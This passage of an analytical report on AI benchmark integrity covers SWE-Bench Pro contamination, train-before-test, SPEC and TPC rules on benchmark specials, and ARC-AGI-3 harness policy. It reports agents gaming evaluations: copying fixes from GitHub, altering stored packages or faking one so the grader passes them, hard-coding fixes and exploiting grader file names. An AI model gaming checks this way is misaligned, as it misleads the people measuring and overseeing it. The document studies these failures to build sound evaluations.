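Another weakness of tasks taken from real projects is that their answers are usually online before the benchmark's designers find the tasks. Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model passed 351 SWE-Bench Pro tasks by copying the original solution from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. They also describe another team's repair of the benchmark. When that team blocked such leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and only 15 of its failures became passes.

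When agents could no longer download a fix from the internet, some altered the stored copies of software packages in their environment or created a fake version of a package. The original grader could then give wrong results because it ran in the same environment. Dan and colleagues now let the agent contact only its model, and they apply its code changes to a fresh copy of the project before grading them.

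Twenty-three engineers spent a total of 404 hours maintaining the benchmark. They checked every fault that automated reviews flagged, and a second engineer tested each rewritten instruction by solving the task from the text alone.

Even a well-maintained benchmark may not stay useful for long. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best result on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% in December 2025 to 97% in September 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had already called that benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. By October, the best agent solved 99.4% of the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. The benchmark could still distinguish between weaker systems, but the best ones had almost no room to improve their scores.

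### Generated variants

Generating new versions of a question is much easier than finding new questions. Many IFEval instructions are templates with a blank for a number, such as "at most N sentences", so a program can produce as many versions as needed. Storing the answer to one version doesn't help a system answer the next.

Pyatkin and colleagues trained some models on one range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested them on another, such as 1 to 20. These models consistently did worse than models trained on the same range as the test. So even a small change in a template can reveal that training has fitted a model to particular values.

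But models trained on a wider range that included the test's did as well as those trained on the test's own range, and often better. Developers who know the templates can therefore prepare for all the variants at once. Doing so may teach a model something useful about following limits, but the low scores on IFBench show that it won't necessarily help with other kinds of instruction.

Publishing the program that generates a benchmark's tasks makes this preparation easier. *LIFT* (2026), another benchmark of instruction following, comes with such a program and a training set. Researchers can use the program to create fresh tests whenever they want, but developers can use it to create just as much practice material. A self-optimizing agent could even write code that solves every task built from a template without calling the model, much as one harness did with household chores in ALFWorld.

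### Tests built from current failures

Another way to keep a benchmark challenging is to add whatever the current models get wrong. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after three rounds. Their result applies to a particular procedure:

1. Developers train a classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories, on the current data.
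2. Annotators find examples that it gets wrong.
3. The organizers mix these examples into the data, and developers train a new classifier on the mixture.

Suppose developers can always get the error rate down to ε on whatever data they receive. After three rounds, a majority vote of the three classifiers has an error rate on the order of ε², provided the initial data is similar enough to the examples people care about. If ε is 5%, the vote's error rate is about 0.25%, ignoring constant factors. More rounds may not reduce it further, because a classifier that concentrates on recent failures can lose what earlier ones had learned. A more complicated design, with several such processes feeding into each other, gets the error rate down to the order of ε³.

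The theorem is about whether models keep improving when they train on a growing collection of earlier models' mistakes. LiveBench and SWE-rebench renew their questions regardless of what models get wrong, and they are meant to measure models rather than to supply training data, so the proof doesn't show that they will stall.

Shirali and colleagues' result for data with some incorrect labels is more relevant to agents. A model that gives the right answer to a mislabeled example appears to fail, so annotators who look for failures collect more and more mislabeled examples. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in SWE-Bench Pro, where faulty tasks accounted for a larger share of the remaining failures as agents improved. A new benchmark made up of tasks that today's best agent fails could therefore contain many faulty ones.

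### Giving every model the same training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model more preparation. They don't consider it malpractice to train on the test task, as opposed to the test data, because a language model initially learns only to predict the next word. Its developers then have to teach it to answer questions and solve problems, and can reasonably consider what people will ask it to do. Developers may add question-and-answer examples to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results.

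They also doubt that anyone could enforce a ban, since it is very hard to find out what a model was trained on. They compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 meters above sea level, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organizers didn't forbid such training, and other athletes took it up.

Their study covered 56 models and two benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has grade-school mathematics problems. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe training practices of this kind. To separate the effect of these practices from that of larger training runs, they fitted the equation

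A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is a model's accuracy, C the computing used to train it, c the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and r the accuracy of random guesses. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models that used the same amount of computing. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then trained every model on the same material and tested them again. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice examples from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose advantage fell to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant.

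Two further experiments support the explanation that the newer models were better prepared. When the researchers gave this training to only some of the older models, those models gained a similar advantage over the rest, which disappeared once all of them had the same training. The second experiment used HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning that normally compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible endings of a text. Newer models had almost no advantage in that format, but they led by about 11 points when the same questions were multiple choice. If they had memorized the answers, they should have led in both formats, so they seem instead to have been better at multiple-choice tests.

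Newer models may still have been better overall, because the equation compares models trained with the same amount of computing, and many newer models used more. Some also needed much less computing to run. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which was almost nine times its size and had taken about as much computing to train.

### Ranking models by what they can learn

Equal training can also make different benchmarks rank models in the same order. In image recognition, rankings have been very stable. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, well-known methods ranked in exactly the same order on ImageNet and ImageNot, a dataset that researchers made as different from ImageNet as they could. Language models' rankings, by contrast, often differ even between benchmarks of the same skill.

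Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, both as released and after training on material from each benchmark. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the benchmarks' rankings agreed. For two benchmarks, τ is the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

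Training raised the average rank correlation between benchmarks (Kendall's τ) from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked an average of about 88% of pairs of models in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

But agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are more accurate. The training might have erased real differences, such as one model's special skill at mathematics. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the final rankings largely followed how much computing had gone into each.

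Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the training revealed abilities the models already had. Before this training, they ranked models that hadn't been tuned to follow instructions by how well the models predicted ordinary text, such as new Wikipedia articles. That ranking closely matched the later benchmark rankings, with an average τ of 0.78.

The method is hard to apply to many current benchmarks because they don't come with training material, and the choice of material can affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems varied by over 16% depending on the dataset.

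One proposal is to have the model practice on the benchmark itself, with almost no correct answers provided. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers each benchmark question 32 times, and the training rewards the responses that agree with the most common answer.

Training on the test questions would ordinarily disqualify a result. Wang and Heckel gave every model the same opportunity to train on them, withheld the correct answers, and checked for overfitting. Models trained on half of the mathematics problems did almost as well on the other half.

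In published results, models made by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reason about mathematics scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After Wang and Heckel's training, the gap nearly vanished. Most of those models had apparently become more familiar with this kind of test rather than better at reasoning, although the published scores came from different papers and perhaps different test conditions. However, a model that had learned from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead.

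The method also took less time than ordinary training. With one small model on GSM8K, a plain test took 19 minutes, Wang and Heckel's method took 6.6 times as long, and training on a large dataset took 32 times as long. But the method isn't suitable for writing code, because agreement between several attempts doesn't reliably show that a program is correct. Wang and Heckel haven't tried it on tasks that require an agent.

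### One plain harness for everyone

Self-optimization changes the harness instead of the weights, so equal preparation would have to take a different form. The simplest option is to use the same basic harness for every model, as SWE-bench does for its "Bash Only" ranking with a small harness called mini-SWE-agent. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, the programmer Willison (2026) welcomed a new set of these results because they came from the benchmark's own team rather than the companies selling the models.

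SWE-rebench also uses one harness for its main comparisons. Its introduction notes that developers often test their harnesses on parts of SWE-bench while building them, and may unintentionally fit them to the benchmark.

A common harness removes this advantage, but it isn't neutral. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that its harness includes certain tools partly because they are associated with the two leading interfaces for coding models. This is sensible because many developers have adopted these tools, but it probably helps models trained with them.

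Testing a model in a plain harness also doesn't show how well a finished product works. In SWE-rebench's February test, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of the tasks with the common harness, at $1.12 per task. Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, used mainly the same model and solved 58.4% at $4.91 per task. The difference is only about four tasks, and Claude Code may have lost some by stopping to ask questions that nobody was there to answer. Customers could answer them, so neither score shows quite how well the product would work for them.

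This approach can't measure self-optimization, because it discards any changes an agent has made to its own harness. The repair agent that went from 50 repairs to 78 would go back to 50.

### The same optimizer and budget for everyone

A closer equivalent of train-before-test would give every model the same chance to benefit from self-optimization. Testers would start with one harness and let the same proposer improve it separately for each model, using the same search tasks, feedback and budget. They would then test each model with its finished harness on fresh tasks.

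The proposer would be hard to choose. If Claude edited every harness, it might write instructions that suited other Claude models especially well. If each model edited its own harness, its result would depend on its skill at both editing and the tasks. Having each model edit its own may be right for comparing complete self-improving systems, but not for comparing executors.

The budget causes similar problems. With $1,000 each, a cheap model could make many more attempts than an expensive one. Giving each model the same number of attempts would favor models that use a lot of computing per attempt. Testers could publish results for both kinds of budget to at least show whether the ranking depends on this choice.

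Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also require training to be sufficient as well as equal. This is harder to ensure for harnesses. In Xu's experiments, the same loop helped some models but hurt GPT-5.6 Luna, whose rule for shortening conversations backfired. Luna was probably much more capable than its final score indicated. Testers would need to run the loop several times per model and check whether longer searches still improved the results.

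That would be expensive. If an attempt cost $1, twenty rounds on 100 tasks would cost $2,000, not counting the proposer. Three searches for each of the 34 models and agents scored on SWE-rebench's February leaderboard would cost about $200,000.

Closed models are less of an obstacle here than in train-before-test. Zhang and colleagues note that some companies don't easily allow outsiders to train their models, but anyone who can call a model can build a new harness around it. The company may still have trained the model on the search tasks or with a very similar harness. Testers can't see that preparation, and they can equalize only the preparation they provide themselves.

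Even a perfect version of this test would measure a model's potential, meaning what it can do after a certain amount of preparation. Zhang and colleagues recommend such tests for people who plan to adapt a model and ordinary tests for people who plan to use it as released. Scores on the two kinds of test can differ greatly. On a benchmark of medical diagnosis, Wang and Heckel's training raised the accuracy of Gemma-3-1B from 21.9% to 42.3%, but a hospital that installed the released model would get the lower figure.

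The same applies to an agent with a good harness. Suppose that, as sold, the repair agent solves 75 of 100 fresh tasks and its rival solves 70, but the rival would solve 85 after the same optimization. A company with engineers and a budget for optimization should probably choose the rival. A small business that just wants its software fixed should buy the repair agent, since it is paying partly for the work that went into the harness.

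## How benchmark keepers have ruled

Buyers of computers have long faced a similar choice, because a server's speed on a benchmark depends both on its chips and on how much work somebody has put into preparing for that benchmark. The organizations behind hardware benchmarks have therefore had to decide which kinds of preparation to accept, and they have been doing so for much longer than anyone has been testing AI agents.

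### SPEC's base and peak results

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a nonprofit that publishes speed tests for computers. AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA sit on the committee for its CPU benchmarks, so competitors write the rules together. SPEC (2026) released the latest edition in May. Its test programs come from real applications, such as a Python interpreter and a chess engine.

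SPEC supplies these programs as source code, which testers normally can't change. Each tester picks a compiler, which translates the source code into instructions for a chip, and chooses its settings. The compiler is to the chip roughly what a harness is to a model, because a better compiler makes programs run faster on the same chip. Compiler writers can try to speed up software in general or just SPEC's programs.

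SPEC (2020) required every technique behind a CPU 2017 result to improve performance for "a class of programs larger than the SPEC CPU 2017 suites". The tester also had to be able to claim publicly and credibly that real applications might benefit. SPEC admitted it is "sometimes hard to draw an exact line" between optimizations that happen to help its benchmarks and those that target them exclusively.

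SPEC also distinguishes between base results, which are compulsory, and peak results, which are optional. For a base result, the tester must use the same compiler settings for all the programs in a suite that are written in the same language, apart from a few approved exceptions. For a peak result, the tester can choose the best settings for each program. The base result represents a customer who cares about speed but "prefers not to invest the time required for tuning of individual programs".

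Peak results can involve a process much like the self-optimization loop. The tester runs a program, records which parts are busiest, recompiles it with that information, and may repeat this several times. SPEC requires the recordings to come from a special training input, while the official timing uses a different one, so the timing input is held out even though the program is the same.

Some software also adapts a program while it runs. SPEC allows this as long as nothing learned in one run affects a later run of the same benchmark. The equivalent for an agent would be letting it take notes during a task but erasing them before the next trial.

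### An Intel compiler and one program in ten

In February 2024, SPEC ruled against a technique in Intel's compiler. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported that SPEC had added a warning to many published results. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* later put the number at more than 2,600.

SPEC's *Lenovo Global Technology ThinkSystem SR860 V3* (2023), the result page for a Lenovo server, carries a warning that the compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a transformation with "narrow applicability". The transformation sped up only one of the ten programs in the suite, the one that converts XML documents into other formats. SPEC said it would no longer publish results that relied on the transformation.

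Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that the transformation could raise the overall score by 9%. That is a lot for one program in ten. The overall score is the geometric mean of the ten programs' speeds, so the affected program would have to run faster by a factor of

1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4

The Lenovo server ran this program about 31 times as fast as SPEC's reference machine and scored 15.2 overall. If the transformation raised the overall score by the full 9%, the server without it would have run the program about 13 times as fast as the reference machine and scored about 13.9 overall.

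ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared a server from the affected generation with a newer one that had nearly identical but faster cores and used a compiler version without the transformation. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs and much slower on the tenth. The servers differed in other ways too, but it is hard to think of a reason other than the missing transformation why only that program would slow down.

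SPEC left the results in its database "for historical reference", although the press wrote that it had invalidated them. Anyone who sorts the database by score will still find the inflated figures and has to read the warning to learn what is wrong with them. The ruling also came after Intel had removed the transformation from its compiler, and presumably after many buyers had chosen their servers.

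SPEC relies on its members, not independent auditors, to review each other's results. Any member can demand the full records behind a published score, and the tester must supply them within ten working days. Competitors have a strong motive to look closely, but they need to know where to look. A compiler can contain thousands of optimizations, and the one at issue raised the total score by less than a tenth.

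SPEC can also retire the programs themselves. SPEC (2026) set November 3, 2026 as the end of submissions for the 2017 edition. Companies may still publish their own results on it, but they have to disclose that SPEC has retired it.

### A test for benchmark specials

The 2026 edition has a much more explicit rule. SPEC bans "benchmark specials", which it defines as techniques "artificially or narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark" in ways that don't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world programs. It provides two objective tests:

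- **Test A.** A technique is a benchmark special if it recognizes a benchmark by something like a name or file path, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark's code or data, or if the technique depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark.
- **Test B.** A technique is not a benchmark special if it speeds up at least one independent, real-world program by more than 1.75%. The tester compares the median of ten runs with the technique and ten without.

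If a technique meets both tests or neither, SPEC's committee looks at less decisive evidence, such as whether the technique works on very different kinds of code or whether a community compiler project has adopted it. Programs written or altered to resemble the benchmark cannot serve as evidence.

Intel's transformation would probably count as a special under Test A, since SPEC concluded that it relied on knowledge of the benchmark's code and data. But Intel could have searched for another program that happened to contain the same pattern. A 2% speedup there would have met Test B and left the decision to the committee.

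One outside program is a low bar, but a technique that works on something its designer never aimed at isn't confined to the benchmark. Xu's evolved harness improved mainly on one of five outside benchmarks, and the edit responsible, which shortened long command outputs, was plainly useful in general. Such a technique may still do much less for ordinary software than the benchmark score implies, and Test B doesn't measure how much less.

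Test B would be a good model for agents because it isolates a single edit. Developers could switch off one rule in a harness and see whether performance falls on an unrelated benchmark. They would need far more than ten runs of a single task, though. A program's running time varies little, and on the Lenovo server the three timings of each program differed by little more than 1%. But for an agent that passes 70% of its tasks, developers would need about 5,300 independent attempts with the edit and as many without it to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 1.75 percentage points.

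SPEC has also dealt with a problem like the answer format that lost the repair agent five passes. Some programs won't compile or run correctly on a particular computer without a special setting, which SPEC calls a portability flag. These flags can vary from program to program, even in base results, but the committee has to approve each one and normally does so only if the program can't run without it. This lets a system do the work it is capable of without permitting it to tune.

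SPEC also explicitly allows "flag mining", in which a tester tries many combinations of compiler settings and keeps the fastest. Base results can therefore be tuned, since a company may have tried thousands of combinations to find the one it used for every program. But general settings can't encode much about any one program, and the timings are steady enough that luck adds little to the winner's score. A proposer that can write any instruction into a harness has far more room to fit the benchmark.

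### The TPC's seven questions and MLPerf's two divisions

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) runs benchmarks for databases. Its specification for TPC-H, a benchmark of how quickly a database answers complex business questions, also bans benchmark specials (TPC, 2022). These are products, technologies or pricing "whose primary purpose is performance optimization of TPC benchmark results" and that have no corresponding use in the real world.

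A company's purpose is hard to prove, so the TPC provides seven questions about things outsiders can observe:

1. Is the feature generally available, documented and supported?
2. Do restrictions limit its use beyond the benchmark?
3. Is it poorly integrated into the larger product?
4. Does it take special advantage of the benchmark's limited nature?
5. Does the vendor discourage customers from using it?
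6. Does it require uncommon expertise?
7. Does anyone buy it or use it for this kind of work, or is there evidence that they will?

No single answer decides the matter. The TPC doesn't require certainty, only that the "clear preponderance" of the evidence point to a benchmark special.

Several of these questions would work well for agents. If a company reports a score from one harness but sells its customers another, it should have to explain why. The questions are less useful for a new research harness, which may have no users even if it is excellent. Popularity also shows only that the product as a whole is useful, since Intel's compiler was a widely used product and still contained the transformation.

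MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast computers train and run AI models. It has two divisions (AIwire, 2025). In the closed division, the rules fix the model, the input data, how systems prepare that data and the required accuracy, so companies compete only on their hardware and the software that runs the model. In the open division, companies can change the model or the algorithm, but their results aren't directly comparable with others.

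Companies also have to respect the distinction in their advertising. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares two results to "clearly identify any difference in version, division, category" and several other conditions.

Under MLPerf's rules for running models, "the framework and system should not detect and behave differently for benchmarks". Entrants also may not encode information about the content of the input data. MLPerf releases the seed for the test's random choices only a week before the deadline, so entrants have little time to tune to a particular sequence.

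The harness that searched LiveMath questions for one telltale sentence would break the spirit of these rules, as would the ALFWorld harness with its table of where objects usually are. But someone would have to read the code to find this out. Putting these harnesses in an open division would only warn readers not to compare their scores with others.

### ARC-AGI-3 without a harness

The ARC Prize Foundation was stricter than any of the hardware organizations when it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It excluded all harnesses from its official leaderboard and gave every model the same five-sentence prompt, with no tools and no advice beyond the instruction to win. Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four models listed at launch, with 0.50% on the semi-private games.

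The people who set the foundation's human baseline had come to a testing center without preparation, strategies or outside tools, and the foundation wanted models to be tested the same way. To support the exclusion, it cited the Duke harness, which raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In its view, a future general intelligence "will not need task-specific external handholding".

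There is a good case against the exclusion. People who use models for work nearly always use them inside a harness, so a score without one doesn't describe anything they could buy. The 97.1% also suggests that some of the failures came from the test conditions, since the same model could perceive that game and work its controls well enough to win once it had suitable help. Wang and colleagues later nearly doubled the average score of a newer Opus model on the public games, using agents that rewrote their own tools and memory as they played.

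It is also doubtful that the official test ran without a harness. The prompt told the model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so software outside the model controlled what it could remember. The foundation also acknowledged that a company could be running its own hidden tools behind its API, the connection through which outsiders use a model. An outside programmer's planning tool would disqualify an entry from the official leaderboard, but the same tool would go unnoticed if the model's developer had built it into the service.

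The foundation expects models to absorb the best ideas from harnesses, as they did with chain-of-thought reasoning, and it can credit the models for them then. In the meantime, it offered harness builders a separate community leaderboard with self-reported scores. It granted that their work is economically valuable but warned against treating the scores as evidence of progress toward general intelligence.

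Its refusal to count scores on the public games is easy to defend, since a harness that only replays human moves gets 100% on them. Excluding all harnesses is harder to defend, because it treats general-purpose memory the same as a strategy for one game.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed how much that distinction matters. The foundation tested the model on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses features that the model's developer designed for managing long conversations.

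For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress the conversation when it gets long. With the standard harness, Astra is like a player who forgets everything after each move except what is on a notepad. The adapter lets it continue its earlier reasoning.

ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings of how much the model reasons before it acts. The table rounds the costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

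| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Points added by the adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
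| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The foundation's summary compares the best result in each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but those two runs used different reasoning settings. The adapter added 35.9 points at the max setting and 45.1 at the high setting. The foundation runs each test only once, so small differences within a column mean little. The 99.9% is the highest of six similar scores, and "about 98%" would describe Astra's performance with the adapter more fairly.

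These features contain no strategies for the ARC-AGI-3 games, and preserving earlier reasoning should help with almost any long task, such as a day of programming. They would still help if the designers changed the colors, the controls and the games themselves. They therefore count as preparation by the criterion that best separates it from tuning, unlike a harness whose author has worked out how a particular kind of game tends to behave.

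Extra computing doesn't explain the gain either, because runs with the adapter cost less at every reasoning setting. Across the public and semi-private games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, presumably because it didn't have to redo reasoning it had lost.

This rules out tuning in the harness but not in the model. OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar games, which would raise the scores in both columns because they use the same weights. The semi-private games make it unlikely that the model had memorized solutions, but they can't rule out practice on similar games, which the foundation calls domain-specific overfitting.

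The adapter's effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival model scores 75% with the standard harness. It would be 12 points ahead of Astra in the same harness, but would seem far behind Astra's 99.9% with the adapter. The rival developer's own features might raise its score to 100% or make no difference at all, and nobody could tell without running the test.

Even a comparison within one column needs some care. The standard harness tests every model under the same conditions, but those conditions suit models that are good at writing notes to themselves. Adapters differ between companies, so the adapter column compares products more than models. The foundation decided to publish both kinds of result from then on and label each. This seems right, because the standard score is better for ranking models under a common interface, while the adapter score comes closer to what a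 customer can get from one of them.

The decision also softened the foundation's March position. The foundation still excludes game-specific help from its official scores, but it no longer excludes all outside help. This creates a new inconsistency, because OpenAI's memory system has a column on the official leaderboard, while an equally general one written by an independent programmer would normally have to go on the community leaderboard.

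The foundation also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a pathfinding program, then wrote others for combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. It was improving its own tools during the test, much as Wang and colleagues' agents did. The foundation described PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and kept them separate from its comparison with people, who could not run code.

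### ARC Prize's current policy

As of November 23, 2026, ARC Prize Foundation's *Official Testing Policy* keeps the two harness labels and sets different requirements for large companies and for everyone else.

A company that sells access to its model is eligible for the main leaderboard only if its gross revenue is more than $10 million a month. The foundation says this ensures "sufficient commercial generalization pressure against benchmark overfitting". A company with that many paying customers would lose them if its model were good only at ARC puzzles.

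The argument is similar to the TPC's question about whether anyone uses the product, and it has the same weakness. Revenue is good evidence that a model can do something besides ARC, but a company can serve its customers well and also train on ARC puzzles. Google's revenue was far above the threshold when the foundation found signs of ARC data in Gemini 3. The threshold also excludes small companies whose models may be general.

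Companies also have to agree not to retain the semi-private tasks, and they can't use repeated evaluations to guide development, which limits how much they can inflate scores by adjusting a system after each result. The foundation publishes results within 30 days of a model's release, or of the evaluation if the model is already public, and donors can't ask it to withhold them. A company therefore can't have a model tested privately and release the result only if it is favorable.

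The foundation inspects independent teams' entries more directly. It verifies only a few of them, and these must be open source, with everything needed to run the system made public. It audits the code for rule violations, logging of sensitive information and calls to unknown services. It then swaps in the semi-private tasks and runs the system itself, with a limit of 12 hours and $10,000.

Only this part of the policy lets the foundation check a harness for shortcuts, and it applies to the teams with the least money. The foundation can't inspect what happens behind a large company's API. Its spending limit also seems flexible for such companies. The policy caps every semi-private run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000.

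The foundation then compares the team's scores on public and semi-private tasks. A system tuned to individual public tasks should do much worse on the semi-private ones, so a large difference suggests such tuning. The foundation allows a difference of up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits vary because the two sets of tasks are not equally hard in every version.

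The 3-point limit is too strict for the number of puzzles. For a system that solves about half of ARC-AGI-2's 120 semi-private puzzles, the standard error is about 4.6 points. If the puzzles behave like random draws, chance alone would put an untuned system outside the limit about half the time.

The limit may be too loose for ARC-AGI-3, because it applies to the absolute difference between the two scores, and the foundation now expects scores to be higher on the semi-private games than on the public ones. Suppose an untuned agent scores 60% on the semi-private games and 50% on the public ones. Its designers could use stored solutions to raise the public score by 25 points, to 75%, without exceeding the 15-point limit.

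It also isn't clear which set is harder. The foundation described the public games as materially easier than the private ones in its April paper, but describes them as harder in its current policy. To avoid this problem, the foundation could run the same model in the standard harness on both sets and check whether the new harness improves scores about equally on each.

The foundation also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time. It expects some gap because anyone can practice on the public tasks, and it treats a shrinking gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where public scores should be higher. But on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation expects semi-private scores to be higher, so a leak would widen the gap.

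If the foundation has reason to believe that someone has targeted its evaluation sets or manipulated a result, it investigates, and its board takes advice from a panel of outside academics. The foundation may remove the result, announce the removal, and bar the offender from future tests, permanently if necessary. These penalties are harsher than SPEC's warning notes and should deter teams that hope to sell their systems.

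Everyone else can use the community leaderboard, where the foundation lightly reviews entries but doesn't normally verify their scores. The foundation can select exceptional open-source entries from there for the main leaderboard if they pass verification. A self-optimized harness can therefore earn an official score, but only after the foundation has read its code and tested it on hidden tasks.

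### The repair agent under these rules

The table shows which of these rules would reveal tuning in the repair agent's six edits. It gives each edit's result on SPEC's two tests, then on the ARC Prize Foundation's comparison of public and hidden scores. The hidden repairs are assumed to come from the same twelve projects as the public ones.

| Edit | SPEC's tests | Extra gap between public and hidden scores |
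|---|---|---|
| Runs the project's tests before submitting | Allowed | None |
| Learns the answer format | Probably allowed, like a portability flag | None |
| Votes over ten attempts | Allowed, but SPEC would count the extra time | None |
| Stores where the known projects tend to have bugs | Unclear | None |
| Hard-codes one fix | Banned | 1 point |
| Exploits how the grader names its files | Banned | None |

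The hidden repairs, like any held-out set from the same projects, would expose only the hard-coded fix, and a 1-point gap is within even the strictest of the foundation's limits. The comparison is more useful for catching agents that have stored dozens of answers.

SPEC's tests do much better because they examine each technique separately. The file-name trick would fail Test A, since it relies on names that only the benchmark supplies. The stored bug locations are harder to judge because the agent could have learned them from the projects' public histories instead of the benchmark, and they would help with new bugs in those projects but not with other software. A committee would have to decide, as SPEC's does when its objective tests disagree.

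But SPEC's tests work only if someone can identify the techniques and switch them off. That is feasible for a published harness of a few hundred lines, especially with an AI auditor like the one Ding and colleagues used, but nearly impossible for a closed product. Even SPEC, which could call on its members' engineers, ruled on Intel's transformation only after Intel had dropped it.

Separate categories don't detect tuning. MLPerf's open division or ARC Prize's community leaderboard could publish the agent's 78 repairs with the file-name trick still in place, and the category label would still be accurate. A second score from the same system adds some information. If the agent solves 50 tasks in a plain harness and 78 in its own, readers learn that its harness added 28, just as the difference between a base and a peak result shows what tuning for individual programs added. They still can't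 tell how much of that gain would carry over to other software.

The labels are still worth having because they prevent a more common mistake. The agent's 78 and a rival's 70 in a plain harness are both accurate, but without labels most people would conclude that the agent has the better model.

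## What a published score should disclose

Leaderboard labels can show that the repair agent scored 78 in its own harness, but not how its developers arrived at that harness. They might have tested one version or a thousand, on the benchmark's 100 repairs or on others. The developers know these details and could report most of them on a single page.

### A record of the search

Readers need ten pieces of information to interpret a self-optimized score. Each one prevents a particular mistake:

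1. Which tasks the system searched on. A score on practiced tasks can otherwise pass for a score on new ones.
2. What feedback the proposer saw. Readers may assume that it saw only totals, when it actually read traces and correct answers and could write rules for single tasks.
3. How many versions the developers scored. Without this number, the best of many scores looks like a single measurement.
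4. How they chose the winner, and whether the published score is the one that decided the choice. If it is, any luck that helped the version win is still in the score.
5. How often they scored anything on the held-out tasks. Ten looks at those tasks turn them into a validation set, but readers will take the result for a first attempt.
6. What the starting harness scored under the same conditions. A 78 looks like an achievement of the search even if the starting harness would have scored 76.
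7. How much computing each harness used per task. Extra attempts can look like a better way of working.
8. Which model proposed the edits, and which edits people made. An agent hasn't improved itself if a stronger model or an engineer did the improving.
9. The final code. People naturally assume that the named model does the work, but Ding and colleagues found a harness that never called its model.
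10. Results on benchmarks that played no part in the search, including bad results. Otherwise a shortcut that works throughout one benchmark can look like a general skill.

The reported number of versions should include those from abandoned searches, which are easy to leave out. Developers who run five searches of 21 versions each and publish the best result have scored 105 versions. If all the versions were equally good, with a true success rate of 70% and independent scores on 100 tasks, choosing the best of 105 would inflate the score by about 12 points, compared with about 9 for the best of 21. A rough count is therefore enough to estimate the effect of luck. A wrong description of the feedback could mislead readers more, because a proposer that analyzes traces can fit its edits to the tasks without any luck.

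Results on held-out tasks matter even when developers use validation scores to choose the final version. Ding and colleagues found that in 14 of 16 Meta-Harness runs, the version with the best validation score gained less on held-out tasks than the version with the best search score gained on the search set.

Developers should also name the exact model that ran the optimized procedures. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) optimized harnesses for GPT-4.1 mini, then ran the best ones with other models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some harnesses improved the other models' scores and some lowered them substantially, so a customer who upgrades to a newer model can't assume the published gain will carry over.

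### Two histories of the same score

The table shows this record for the repair agent, with invented details where the example had none. The last column describes a second invented agent, which uses the same executor and also completes 78 of the 100 repairs.

| Disclosure | Repair agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search tasks | All 100 repairs in the benchmark | 60 repairs from other projects |
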